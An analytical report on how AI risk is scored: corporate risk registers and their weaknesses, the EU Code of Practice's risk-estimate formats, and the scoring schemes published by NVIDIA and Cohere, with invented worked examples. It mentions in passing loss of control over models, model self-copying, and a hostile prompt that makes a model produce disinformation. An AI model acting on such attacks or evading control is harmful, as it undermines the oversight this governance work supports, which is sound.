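With a control grade of 3, the chatbot's score falls from 15 to 6, the same as in the row above. But the formula is wrong at both ends of the grading scale. The weakest control, graded 1, still cuts the score by a fifth, to 12, and a control graded 5 cuts it to zero, however bad the harm would be. The grade also needs the same evidence as before, because the formula doesn't connect a 3 with a measured drop in errors.

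Some controls look adequate in a register but work poorly in practice. Australia's financial conduct regulator, ASIC (2024), found firms that had identified the risk of a wrong AI output and noted that the customer could contest it, but had not considered customers who abandon the transaction, perhaps without knowing that they could object or that the firm had used AI. "Customers can complain" would likewise be a poor control for the refund chatbot, because the customers harmed are the ones who believe the chatbot and leave.

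A residual score can also go out of date when a control fails or the system changes. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA (2026), examined a sample of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025 and criticised their reliance on one-off and sample-based checks. Few had continuous monitoring that would promptly detect a failing control. In one of ASIC's cases, an outside vendor recalibrated the scores that a lender used to predict defaults, and the lender noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing".

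The size of the reduction also depends on what "inherent" means. The Australian Government's *Inherent risk assessment*, part of its guidance for agencies, assumes that baseline controls are already in place. Under that definition, if the shop treated answering from current terms and checking samples as standard practice, its inherent score would be 6 and it would have no reduction to report. In the *AI Risk Map User Guide*, written for a risk-assessment tool, the inherent rating is a preset base level adjusted for survey evidence from the vendor and the company.

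### One score for a whole system

Governance software automates much of this. According to ServiceNow's *Risk assessment methodologies*, its AI risk product uses likelihood, impact and control effectiveness to calculate inherent and residual scores for each risk. With an add-on, it combines these into one score for each AI system. The documentation doesn't specify whether that score is an average, a maximum or something else, and administrators can write their own methods. Tech Jack Solutions sells a register whose dashboard shows an average score across risks, while the Australian Government's tool requires agencies to use the highest rating in any category as the overall rating.

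The choice can reverse the order of systems, as in this invented example with six risks for each.

| System | Residual scores | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund chatbot | 20, 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Sales forecaster | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hiring tool | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 20 |

The chatbot risk that scored 20 might be a leak of customers' payment details, yet averaging ranks the chatbot below the sales forecaster. Averaging also rewards teams for padding their lists, since the chatbot team could lower its average further, to 3.4, by adding four more trivial risks with a score of 1.

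Using the maximum keeps the leak visible, but it gives the chatbot the same score as the hiring tool, which has six problems of that size. Fixing five of them would not change the hiring tool's score.

The maximum is the better rule for deciding which systems need a closer look, since one serious problem is reason enough. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which proposes an assessment method based on scenarios, uses the maximum within each group of scenarios so that milder ones don't lower the group's rating. It also reports a grid showing how many scenarios fall at each combination of severity and likelihood. A board that saw those counts could quickly tell the chatbot from the hiring tool.

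The same problem can occur inside a single row. When a risk has several possible outcomes, the UK toolkit lets teams either take a weighted average of their impacts or use the highest impact. If one outcome has an impact of 1 and a weight of 90%, and another has an impact of 5 and a weight of 10%, the average is 1.4, so the team records a possible catastrophe as close to negligible. Using the highest impact avoids this, provided the team pairs it with the likelihood of the catastrophe, as the IEC advises.

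### What is known about real registers

Very little is publicly known about corporate AI risk registers because most are private. There seems to be no public count of how many companies keep one, and the available surveys cover other practices, which a company could have without keeping a register. White & Case (2025), a law firm, found that 79% of 159 respondents had controls to keep their AI trustworthy and lawful, but it only asked those who already included AI and other new technologies in their company-wide risk management. SC Media's *Security risk assessments for AI tools nearly double* reports a World Economic Forum survey in which 64% of business leaders assessed the security of their AI tools. AuditBoard, which sells risk software, reported that 25% of businesses had a fully implemented AI governance programme, according to FF News' *AuditBoard Research Finds Only 25 Percent of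 Businesses Have Fully Implemented AI Governance Programmes*.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the public documents of 200 large companies to estimate that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risk, plus or minus about eight percentage points. This is weak evidence about risk registers because, as they recognise, a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it without managing it.

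Financial regulators can demand to see more. The Australian regulator ASIC collected information on 624 uses of AI at 23 firms, as of December 2023. About half the firms had updated their risk policies or procedures for AI, and very few raised the risk of algorithmic bias without prompting. One firm required staff to enter every model in a central register, but found that some were missing when it answered ASIC's questions. These findings are three years old and cover one industry in one country, but they are among the few that come from inside companies.

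Most of the banks in the Singapore review rated each AI system on its impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relied on it, so a rating in a company's records needn't come from likelihood and severity. Complexity and reliance may affect the chance of failure, but they don't measure it. Singapore has since issued guidelines for all financial institutions, which take effect in October 2027. The guidelines let firms tailor their approach, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), so they may not make ratings comparable between banks.

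The best-documented example of how people reach the ratings is a risk register that researchers at a national research organisation in Australia built for eight AI projects. It had fields for causes, existing mitigations and risk owners. *QB4AIRA* (2023) describes the interviews, which lasted about an hour and a half and involved a risk assessor, one or two observers and up to four project staff. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) adds that the team chose three to five questions for each of eight ethical principles and used a three-by-three matrix. Some projects were rated high-risk for privacy, reliability and transparency. Because each interview had only one assessor, the exercise can't show whether another assessor would have given the same ratings.

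*Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool that helps people think of harms while they design AI applications, measured how much raters agreed on the likelihood and severity of harms. Seven raters graded 895 harms on four-point scales, with three raters for each harm. Kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, so the raters agreed little more than they would have by chance.

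Companies might do better than the *Farsight* raters, who had no probability bands and only stated how strongly they agreed that a harm was likely or severe. Those raters also weren't a company's own staff grading a system they knew. Still, a company that wants to rely on its scores should first have two people grade the same rows separately.

### Replacing judgement with 64 factors

To reduce guesswork by assessors, Murphy and Matthews break likelihood and impact into 64 factors that a company can observe, such as the sensitivity of its data, the frequency of security incidents and the depth of its documentation. Each relevant factor adds one point to a starting grade of 1. For the exposure of sensitive data, for example, many users, very sensitive data and very valuable data would give an impact grade of at least 4.

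Listing the factors should make it harder to overlook something, and a reviewer can check whether there is evidence for each one. It should also make an overly optimistic score harder to hide, which matters because a high score can delay a product launch. But the points aren't tied to any probability. If two likelihood factors apply to the refund chatbot, say a complex model and frequently changing terms, its likelihood is at least 3 whether it gets 4% of answers wrong or 0.04%. Four factors are enough for the top grade, and a minor factor counts as much as a major one unless the assessor adjusts the weights, which again requires judgement.

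The framework is a sensible checklist, but its scoring rule is not yet proven. Murphy and Matthews have not tested the framework in practice, and they acknowledge that it needs empirical validation in organisations, including on whether it reduces incidents or improves decisions.

### Whether the numbers matter

People who find the scores unconvincing often defend registers because they make someone responsible for each risk, and because filling them in gets people from different departments to talk to each other. The regulators' findings fit this defence quite well. ASIC mostly described missing models, overlooked harms to customers and poor monitoring, which better scoring calculations would not have fixed. APRA likewise expects clear ownership, an inventory and continuous monitoring. *Computer-Supported Risk Identification for the Holistic Management of Risks* (2015), a paper on generating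 registers automatically, proposes judging a register by whether it lists the right risks and what it costs to produce, but it also recommends quantifying risks because people interpret "high" and "low" differently.

The defence has two weaknesses. First, companies do use the numbers to make decisions. According to ServiceNow's documentation, risk scores inform decisions about whether an AI system can move to its next stage. A red or amber cell can also determine who has to approve a product. Scores meant only to start a conversation shouldn't be used this way. Second, a register doesn't guarantee any conversation. ServiceNow's software can generate a list of risks from answers on a request form, with an analyst checking the results. This is efficient, but it involves much less discussion than a meeting where engineers and frontline staff argue about the risks. There is also no good evidence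 yet that AI registers reduce harm, with or without scores.

The defence is strongest for the text columns: cause, controls, owner and review date. In the chatbot's row, the shop could replace both scores with "4% of eligible customers wrongly refused before controls, 1% after, limit 2%". The head of customer service would still own the problem, and anyone could check the figures by rerunning the test.

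## The systemic risk estimate in the EU Code of Practice

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate the chance that a leading AI model helps someone build a biological weapon. Nobody can measure that chance with a test, as they can a chatbot's error rate. The Code's safety chapter, which independent experts completed in July 2025, lists the risk matrix as one way to express the estimate. The chapter's examples range from a single word to a pair of numerical ranges, so two developers can both follow it while giving the regulator very different amounts of information.

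### Who the chapter covers and what signing does

The chapter applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the few companies that put the most capable models on the EU market. The experts who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of such a model in a 2025 statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. A business that only uses one of these models has no duties under the chapter.

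Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act obliges every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), describe the Code as a guide to demonstrating compliance and add that adherence is not conclusive evidence of it. The European Commission could therefore find that a signatory had not assessed its risks properly, even if the signatory had filed a matrix for every risk.

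In the legal commentary *Taming systemic risk*, Torraco nevertheless calls the Code "quasi-binding" because it offers a recognised path to compliance. That seems right, since a company that doesn't sign has to build its own case that it complies.

The Code's drafters had little choice about which two quantities to estimate, because the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Under Article 56, as summarised by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), codes of practice are also expected to take both into account, but the Act left the format of the estimate open.

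### What the measure requires

Under Measure 3.4, a signatory estimates the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk it has identified. It must use "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods" and draw on its earlier analysis and on information about serious incidents. The estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative, qualitative or a mixture, and the signatory expresses it as a risk score, risk matrix or probability distribution, or in "other adequate formats".

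| Format | Example in the Code | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative score | "moderate" or "critical" | A level of risk, without the likelihood or severity behind it |
| Qualitative matrix | "probability: unlikely" x "impact: high" | Two grades, without a level of risk |
| Quantitative matrix | "X-Y%" x "X-Y EUR damage" | Two ranges, without a time period |

The Code's names for some formats are confusing. A risk score is usually a number, but the Code's example is a word, and both of its example "matrices" are single entries with no rule for combining the likelihood and severity ratings. A careful signatory would add such a rule, but the measure doesn't require it. The Code gives no example of a probability distribution, the most informative format it lists.

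The word "other" in "other adequate formats" also implies that the three named formats, including the matrix, are adequate. A signatory can cite this wording if anyone objects that a matrix is too crude. A regulator would do better to challenge the method behind the matrix, because the state-of-the-art requirement applies to methods.

### From a scenario to a number

The estimate comes late in a longer process. Every signatory must consider four risks and look for others. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios, gathers outside information, tests the AI model and builds a risk model, which sets out how the harm could occur. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains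 that these steps inform one another. For example, findings from the risk model should shape the tests.

In an invented example, a developer considers a scenario in which criminals use its model to write a self-spreading computer worm that causes €10–50 billion of damage. It estimates a 20% chance that a capable group tries this in a given year, a 10% chance that the group gets past the model's safeguards, and a 5% chance that the worm then spreads widely. Multiplying the three gives a 0.1% chance per year and an expected annual loss of €10–50 million.

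A security expert who thinks half of such groups would get past the safeguards can change the 10% to 50%, which raises the result to 0.5%.

### What the formats lose

If the developer reports its estimate as a quantitative matrix cell, with a probability of 0.05–0.5% and a loss of €10–50 billion, the expected loss could be anywhere from €5 million (0.05% of €10 billion) to €250 million (0.5% of €50 billion). That is a fiftyfold range, whereas the developer's own analysis had a fivefold range.

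The expected loss can vary fiftyfold within a cell, because the top of one band is ten times its bottom and the top of the other is five times its bottom. If the top of each band were only twice the bottom, the expected loss would vary fourfold. But narrow bands are useful only if there is enough evidence to place a risk in one of them, and for loss of control over a model there probably isn't.

Wide cells also make risks hard to compare. A cell for probabilities of 0.5–5% and losses of €1–10 billion covers expected losses from €5 million to €500 million, including every value in the worm's cell. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, couldn't tell from the two cells which risk was larger.

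A matrix can also fail to show changes in risk. If the safeguards weakened and 40% of the groups got past them, the yearly chance of the worm would quadruple to 0.4%, but the cell would stay the same. A developer that tracked only the cell would miss this increase, although under the Code it should update its report when a material change undermines its case that the risk is acceptable.

A reader also can't tell whether a range such as 0.05–0.5% expresses the developer's uncertainty or is just a band on a scale. A developer confident that the probability is 0.1% could report the same cell as one that thinks anything from 0.05% to 0.5% is plausible. The missing time period makes the estimate more ambiguous.

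The verbal version doesn't specify any ranges unless the developer defines its words. If one company uses "unlikely" for a 10% chance and another for a 0.1% chance, the same cell covers a hundredfold difference in likelihood, and "high" impact can be ambiguous too. Written definitions can make a verbal cell as informative as a numerical one, but Measure 3.4 doesn't explicitly require them.

A probability distribution avoids most of these problems, though it is only as accurate as the probabilities used to build it. For a different cyber risk, a developer might estimate a 1% yearly chance of losses above €1 billion, a 0.1% chance of losses above €10 billion and a 0.01% chance of losses above €100 billion. Losses of €1–10 billion add at least €9 million to the expected yearly loss, losses of €10–100 billion add at least €9 million, and larger losses add at least €10 million, for a total of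 at least €28 million. A matrix entry for any one of these bands would leave out about two-thirds of that €28 million.

Expressing severity in euros suits cyber-attacks better than the other risks. A developer could estimate the harm from a manipulated election in euros, but the figure would mostly reflect how the developer chose to value democracy. It is more honest to give such harm a verbal severity grade with a written description, which could be paired with a numerical likelihood.

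### Risk tiers and the safety margin

After estimating a risk, the signatory decides whether it is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it does this mainly with risk tiers, which it must define in terms of what the model can do. Including risk estimates in the tiers is optional. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk outside the four named ones, the signatory can use other criteria.

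The acceptance decision must take the risk analysis into account, but no rule makes a particular probability or matrix cell unacceptable, so the estimate has limited influence. A developer could rate the worm's likelihood as "unlikely" and its severity as "high", then accept the risk mainly because the model had not reached the developer's top tier for hacking ability.

The signatory must also justify how its tiers keep risks acceptable, which seems difficult without a serious estimate. To say that a model just below a hacking tier is safe enough to release, a developer needs some idea of how much damage the model could do and how likely that damage is, and a one-word score doesn't provide either.

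The decision must include a safety margin. The Code does not specify the size of the margin, but lists uncertainties it must cover: the model may become more capable after the assessment, tests may not have brought out everything the model can do, similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past, and users may get around the safeguards.

A numerical estimate makes the margin easy to apply. Suppose the developer accepts at most a 0.3% yearly chance of a worm on this scale and estimates the chance at 0.1%, which is within the limit. If similar estimates have turned out up to five times too low, a prudent developer would multiply by five, get 0.5% and conclude that the risk is unacceptable. If the estimate were a matrix cell covering 0.05–0.5%, the limit would fall inside that range, so the developer couldn't tell whether the risk was acceptable even without a margin. If the estimate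 were "unlikely", the developer could raise the rating by one grade, but the size of that margin would depend on how the grades were defined, and the developer may never have defined them.

The signatory must also judge the overall risk, as under the draft standard prEN 18228. Verbal ratings cannot be combined into a total the way probabilities can. For example, if four independent risks each have a 0.5% chance of occurring in a given year, the chance that at least one occurs that year is about 2%.

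Measure 4.2 bars the signatory from proceeding if the risks are unacceptable, until it has reduced them and repeated the assessment. If the risks are acceptable, the signatory explains why in a Model Report to the AI Office, including its estimates, its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would fail. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. These correspond roughly to residual and inherent risk in a corporate risk register. For the worm, the risk might be 0.1% with safeguards and 1% without them.

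### How the wording changed

Over successive drafts, the Code came to name formats for the risk estimate but did less to make the results comparable. Under the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, signatories would identify the pathways to a risk and the probability of harm through each. They would also sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity". The drafters wondered whether that name would cause confusion, because severity is only one part of risk under the Act.

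The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, replaced them with "risk tiers". A separate measure called for estimating the level of risk with rigorous quantitative or qualitative techniques, but did not mention a score or a matrix. Signatories could base their tiers on expected harm, capabilities or other measures. Where possible, they were to define the tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The draft also proposed numerical targets, including one for reporting uncertainty for every model evaluation that signatories used as evidence.

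The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced the targets with sharper reporting commitments. It described the purpose of risk analysis as understanding the severity and probability of each risk.

The final chapter states more directly than the second draft that companies must estimate both likelihood and severity, and it lists the formats they may submit. But the rules on tiers no longer include the common scale, and companies must now start from capabilities when they define tiers. A month before the final text appeared, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, argued for an approach closer to the earlier one, in which tiers could classify AI systems by expected harm and each tier would have specific safeguards.

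### What had emerged by late 2026

Signatories send the full Model Report to the AI Office and publish at most a summary, from which they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary needs only a high-level description of the results, so a developer could give the AI Office a probability distribution and publicly describe the risk only as "moderate". The Future of Life Institute (2025) has compared the Code with five developers' published frameworks on how they make decisions and assign responsibility, but this comparison doesn't show which formats the confidential reports use.

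The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives some idea of what an outside expert group expected risk estimation to produce. The template, written for an imaginary company, follows the third draft of the Code. It lists five outputs of risk estimation, including numerical estimates of likelihood and harm "where possible" and uncertainty bounds for each estimate, but no matrix. One of its scenarios is a worm that does $10–100 billion of damage, but the template gives no probability for the worm, so the scenario could not be placed in a likelihood-severity matrix. METR (2025) cautions that even a later version of the template may not fully adhere to the Code.

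Official guidance has gone further on who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), dated 28 October, interprets the commitment on this and provides a detailed checklist. One way to meet the commitment is to put risk assessment under an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. This makes it harder for someone with a launch deadline to change an estimate from "likely" to "unlikely", though the guidance doesn't define either word.

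The Commission has been able to enforce the rules only since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The Commission doesn't appear to have publicly penalised anyone for a weak risk estimate.

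Enforcement capacity may be a problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. A team of that size would benefit from estimates it could compare without first working out what each company means by "high".

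### Is the flexibility worth it?

The drafters had good reasons to leave the format open. In notes to the second draft, they explained that they wanted to follow existing risk management standards without prescribing a fixed process that might not suit these models. There is no record of past losses of control to calculate a frequency from, and a developer required to give a percentage might make one up. Different formats also suit different risks, and an open list leaves room for better methods. The Code applies the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment, so a vague estimate should lead to more caution.

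Defenders can add that the format applies only to the conclusion of a long report. The AI Office also receives the risk model, the test results and the justification for release, and it can ask for records of how the company reached its decisions. A company that wrote "unlikely" after careful work would have plenty of evidence to support that estimate.

This defence depends on the state-of-the-art requirement, whose meaning is unsettled. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap. The Future Society, a non-profit that co-wrote the paper, notes in a summary that neither the Act nor the Code explains what makes a practice state of the art or how to decide between competing claims. It proposes three criteria: providers must be able to adopt the practice, its burden must be proportionate, and independent reviewers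 must be able to check it. It also wants the AI Office to keep a register of practices that qualify.

A matrix cell described in undefined words fails the last criterion, because a reviewer can't check whether a risk is "unlikely" without knowing what would count as likely. A company also can't defend its matrix by pointing out that its competitors use the same one, because the Code defines best practice as what providers accept among themselves, and the state of the art has to go beyond that.

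The case for flexibility justifies letting companies choose a format, but not leaving the terms undefined. A company that can't justify a percentage can still write down what it means by "unlikely", over what period, and how bad a "high" impact would be. The AI Office could ask for this in guidance without reopening the Code, because signatories have already agreed to read the chapter together with such guidance. For the worm, the developer would only need to add the line "0.1% a year, plausibly 0.05–0.5%, for damage of €10–50 billion" to its matrix.

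## Risk scores and rating tables published by AI developers

The risk estimates developers send to the EU's AI Office are confidential, so outsiders have to judge developers' methods mainly from their published frameworks. Several large developers base these frameworks on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Three companies have published something closer to a likelihood-severity matrix. The chipmaker NVIDIA has a formula for scoring hazards; Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, has a table of ratings in words; and the South Korean internet company NAVER has a grid that it calls a matrix. Only NVIDIA's formula combines likelihood with severity, though it doesn't count how much harm a hazard does.

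### NVIDIA's category for each product

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of NVIDIA's method that applies from August 2025. NVIDIA defines frontier models as general-purpose models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. It was not developing any at the time, so the paper explains how the company's ordinary risk process would handle one.

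NVIDIA first assigns each product a model risk (MR) category from MR1 to MR5. It grades the product from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest grade becomes the category. Retail gets a 1 for intended use, healthcare a 3 and defence a 4. Text generation gets a 2 for capabilities, and a "wide variety of undefined capabilities", the mark of a frontier model, gets a 5. A model that only answers queries gets a 1 for autonomy, and an agent that acts without the user's approval gets a 5. A text generator that answers patients' questions would be MR3 because of its use in healthcare. An agent that reorders a shop's stock without approval would be MR5, the same category as a frontier model.

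The category determines who has to approve the product. At MR5, the developers must complete a detailed risk assessment and get approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. At MR4, the head of the business unit approves the assessment. At MR3, engineers document their safeguards and test results, and NVIDIA reviews these periodically. Below MR3, they document only the test results. A product that moves from transport to defence goes from MR3 to MR4 and needs approval from the head of the business unit before release.

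Assigning a category doesn't require estimating a probability. A driverless car's perception system stays at MR3 even if it works perfectly, because ordinary safeguards don't lower the category. NVIDIA can lower it only by restricting what the product does, for example by testing an MR5 model under well-defined conditions and technically preventing its use outside them. This is a sensible rule for deciding who should review a product, because a team can't avoid scrutiny by promising a good filter. Canada's impact levels are weaker in this respect, since a strong score for safeguards can lower them. Simkin and colleagues concede that such a simple method has reliability problems, but consider it a better proxy for risk than the amount of computing power behind a model.

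### The hazard score

The detailed assessment gives each hazard the 1-to-64 score mentioned earlier:

Risk score = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Grades |
|---|---|
| Frequency | High probability 4, medium 3, low 2, very low 1 |
| Duration | Permanent 2, intermittent 1, transient 0.5 |
| Speed of onset | Instantaneous 2, rapid 1, gradual or cumulative 0.5 |
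| Detectability | Latent fault 2, hard to detect 1, easily detectable 0.5 |
| Predictability | Random 2, uniform 1, localized 0.5 |

NVIDIA's risk score has three parts, each running from 1 to 4. Frequency represents likelihood, duration and speed of onset together represent severity, and the third part is observability. Engineers have long used similar scores in failure mode and effects analysis, which multiplies severity by frequency and by how hard a fault is to detect.

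The frequency grades have no probabilities or time period attached. They also compress large differences. Going from "very low" to "high" multiplies the score by four, even if the more frequent hazard is a million times more likely.

The bigger problem is severity. No factor measures how many people a hazard harms or how much money they lose. "Localized" sounds like a limit on the damage, but it is a grade of predictability. The formula can therefore produce rankings like this one:

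| Hazard | Frequency | Duration + onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster: permanent, instantaneous, latent, random | 1 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 16 |
| Frequent glitch: transient, rapid, latent, random | 4 | 0.5 + 1 | 2 + 2 | 24 |

The glitch might scramble a shop's product recommendations for a few seconds. Ranking it above a disaster can be correct if the disaster is so unlikely that its expected harm is smaller. But the disaster scores 16 whether it kills one person or a million, so the scores can't be used to tell whether the ranking is correct.

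Two examples from earlier sections show the same thing in monetary terms. Before controls, the refund chatbot could cost customers $200,000 a year, while the computer worm had an expected cost of €10–50 million a year. The chatbot's errors are frequent (4), intermittent (1), rapid (1), hard to detect (1) and random (2), so it scores 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. The worm has a very low probability (1). If its damage is permanent, instantaneous, easy to detect and random, it scores 1 × 4 × 2.5 = 10. Another assessor might grade the worm differently, but a hazard with a very low probability can score at most 16, so the chatbot would still rank first.

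Speed of onset also counts as much as permanence in the severity score. A pandemic that builds up over months scores 2.5 because its harm is permanent but gradual, while the sudden, irreversible loss of one user's photos scores 4.

Simkin and colleagues define observability, one part of risk, as how well people can control or detect a hazard, but its two factors cover only detection and prediction. A worm that everyone notices gets the lowest detectability grade even if nobody can stop it.

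NVIDIA chose this design so that engineers could compare very different risks, such as a security flaw and a biased output, and make trade-offs between them. Simkin and colleagues argue that because people perceive risk differently, the exact size of any one risk offers little insight, and its relative level is more useful. Such comparisons are difficult because deaths and discrimination have no common unit, but a score that leaves out the amount of harm can't show which of two risks is larger, even in relative terms.

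The formula is more useful as a guide to safeguards, because engineers can act on each factor. They can filter prompts to make a hazard less frequent, require human approval to slow it down, or practise emergency responses to shorten it. They can also restrict a model's uses to make its failures more predictable. NVIDIA could keep these benefits and add a factor for the number of people harmed or the amount lost.

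### An example score the formula can't produce

NVIDIA's template for recording an assessment has one worked example, in which someone uses a hostile prompt to make a model produce disinformation. The hazard's score starts at 49, which is not a possible value, and falls to 5 after three controls.

The formula cannot produce a score of 49. Each sum in brackets can be 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, so the largest products of the two sums are 16, 12 and 10. A score of 49 would need a product of 49 at a frequency of 1, 24.5 at 2, about 16.3 at 3, or 12.25 at 4. The first three exceed the maximum of 16, and no product lies between 12 and 16. The 324 possible combinations of grades give 36 different scores, and the closest below and above 49 are 48 and 64.

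A score of 5 is possible, so the 49 may be an error for 48. The three controls are a toxic-prompt filter, which reduces frequency; a rate limit, which slows the onset; and a hidden watermark, which makes AI output easier to detect. None of them changes duration or predictability, so the score can fall from 48 to 5 only if frequency drops from the highest grade to the lowest. For example, 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48 could become 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5. If the starting score was meant to be 64, the same controls couldn't bring it below 6.25.

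The example therefore assumes that the filter reduces a high probability of disinformation to a very low one. The owner of the refund chatbot needed a second test to justify a similar drop, but NVIDIA's example cites no test. The figures may be placeholders, since this is a template, but they are the only hazard scores in the paper. Simkin and colleagues list cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination as possible hazards of frontier models but score none of them.

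### How SaferAI marked NVIDIA

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, scored NVIDIA's paper item by item in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, on a scale from 0% (absent) to 100% (exemplary). It gave NVIDIA 0% for a precisely defined risk modelling methodology. The score is fair because the item measures whether a developer has a structured way to trace how a hazard leads to harm, such as an event tree, which maps the possible consequences of an event. NVIDIA published a formula for combining the grades but does not explain how to arrive at them.

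SaferAI's summary of NVIDIA lists a "robust risk modeling methodology" as a strength and "lacking risk modeling" as a weakness. SaferAI's scores for individual items support only the weakness.

SaferAI gave NVIDIA 50% for prioritising severe and probable risks, and praised it for splitting severity into parts and adding observability. This is too generous, because neither part of severity measures the amount of harm. SaferAI also repeated the example in which the score falls from 49 to 5. It rightly objected that NVIDIA doesn't explain how it reached the two numbers or why 5 is acceptable, but it didn't point out that the formula can't produce 49. SaferAI probably missed both problems because its criteria check whether a framework describes a process rather than whether the process is any good.

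SaferAI also gave NVIDIA 10% for defining its risk tolerance. NVIDIA links the MR category to the "maximum permissible harm" but never states that maximum. The reviewers suggest that the company could easily set a limit on the residual score, but warn that such a limit would be abstract and need a good justification. With this formula, a limit would do more harm than good, since a limit of 10 would accept the worm and reject the refund chatbot. The reviewers would prefer NVIDIA to state its tolerance as the probability of a specific number of deaths or amount of damage, which would avoid this problem.

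### Cohere's ratings for business settings

Cohere sells its models to companies, some of which run them on their own servers. The first version of its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* rates four example harms, each in a particular setting.

| Harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory output | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
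| Child sexual abuse material | Misuse of an AI writing assistant | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Misuse of a model to write malicious code | Low | High to very high |

The framework has no rule for combining the two ratings, but a reader can still order some of the harms. Discriminatory output, such as biased CV summaries, ranks at least as high as insecure code on both scales, and child abuse material ranks at least as high as malware on both. The other four of the six possible pairs, such as discriminatory output and child abuse material, have no clear order.

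Cohere describes the ratings as illustrative and gives a short reason for each. The reasons show that the table uses "likelihood" in more than one sense. Discriminatory output is rated "high" because there is a large body of research on it. That research is good evidence that the harm is real, but it doesn't show how often the harm occurs in a customer's hiring department. Child abuse material is rated "low" because employers typically have controls on how staff use company systems. This is a residual rating, meaning it takes controls into account. The reason given for the discrimination rating mentions no controls, so the two ratings are not comparable.

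The "low" ratings also depend on controls that the customers run. In fully private deployments, Cohere has no access to the customer's data or computing environment, so it can't check whether the controls exist. It says it works with these customers to make sure they understand that they are responsible for monitoring. Cohere could support the ratings better by asking them to report how many misuse attempts their controls catch.

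### The case for rating only evidenced risks

Cohere defends its approach mainly by arguing that risk depends on where people use a model. It points out that the same harms would have a different profile in a consumer chatbot. This is right, since a hiring manager using a CV tool has little opportunity or reason to ask it for malware. The draft European standard prEN 18228 makes a similar allowance.

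Cohere's "low" ratings, however, apply only as long as the model stays where Cohere expects it to be. Cohere lists model theft among its key risks, and a thief who copied the model would not be bound by any employer's acceptable use rules.

Cohere also confines its framework to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". In passages reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it declines to set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with nuclear weapons or copy itself. It objects that studies of their likelihood use immature methods and often lack a clear account of how the harm would occur. For example, it criticises research on biological weapons for covering access to information but not the other steps an attacker needs, and for not systematically comparing AI models with the internet.

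These are reasonable demands of a risk model. An attacker who gets a recipe from a chatbot still has to obtain materials and make the weapon, and a chatbot that only repeats a web page adds little. But weak evidence about a likelihood doesn't make the likelihood low. Cohere could have listed these harms in its table with a severity of "very high" and a likelihood of "unknown", which would have given customers more information than leaving them out. The EU Code of Practice instead treats poor data as a reason for caution.

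The ratings don't determine whether Cohere releases a model either. As SaferAI quotes it, the company's "bright line" is that tests show no significant regressions compared with previously launched versions. This rule can catch a sudden decline but not necessarily a slow one. Suppose the share of harmful answers starts at 2% and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each version, too little for the test to detect. If Cohere compares each version only with the one before, ten versions could pass while the share doubles to 4%. A fixed maximum for the share would prevent this.

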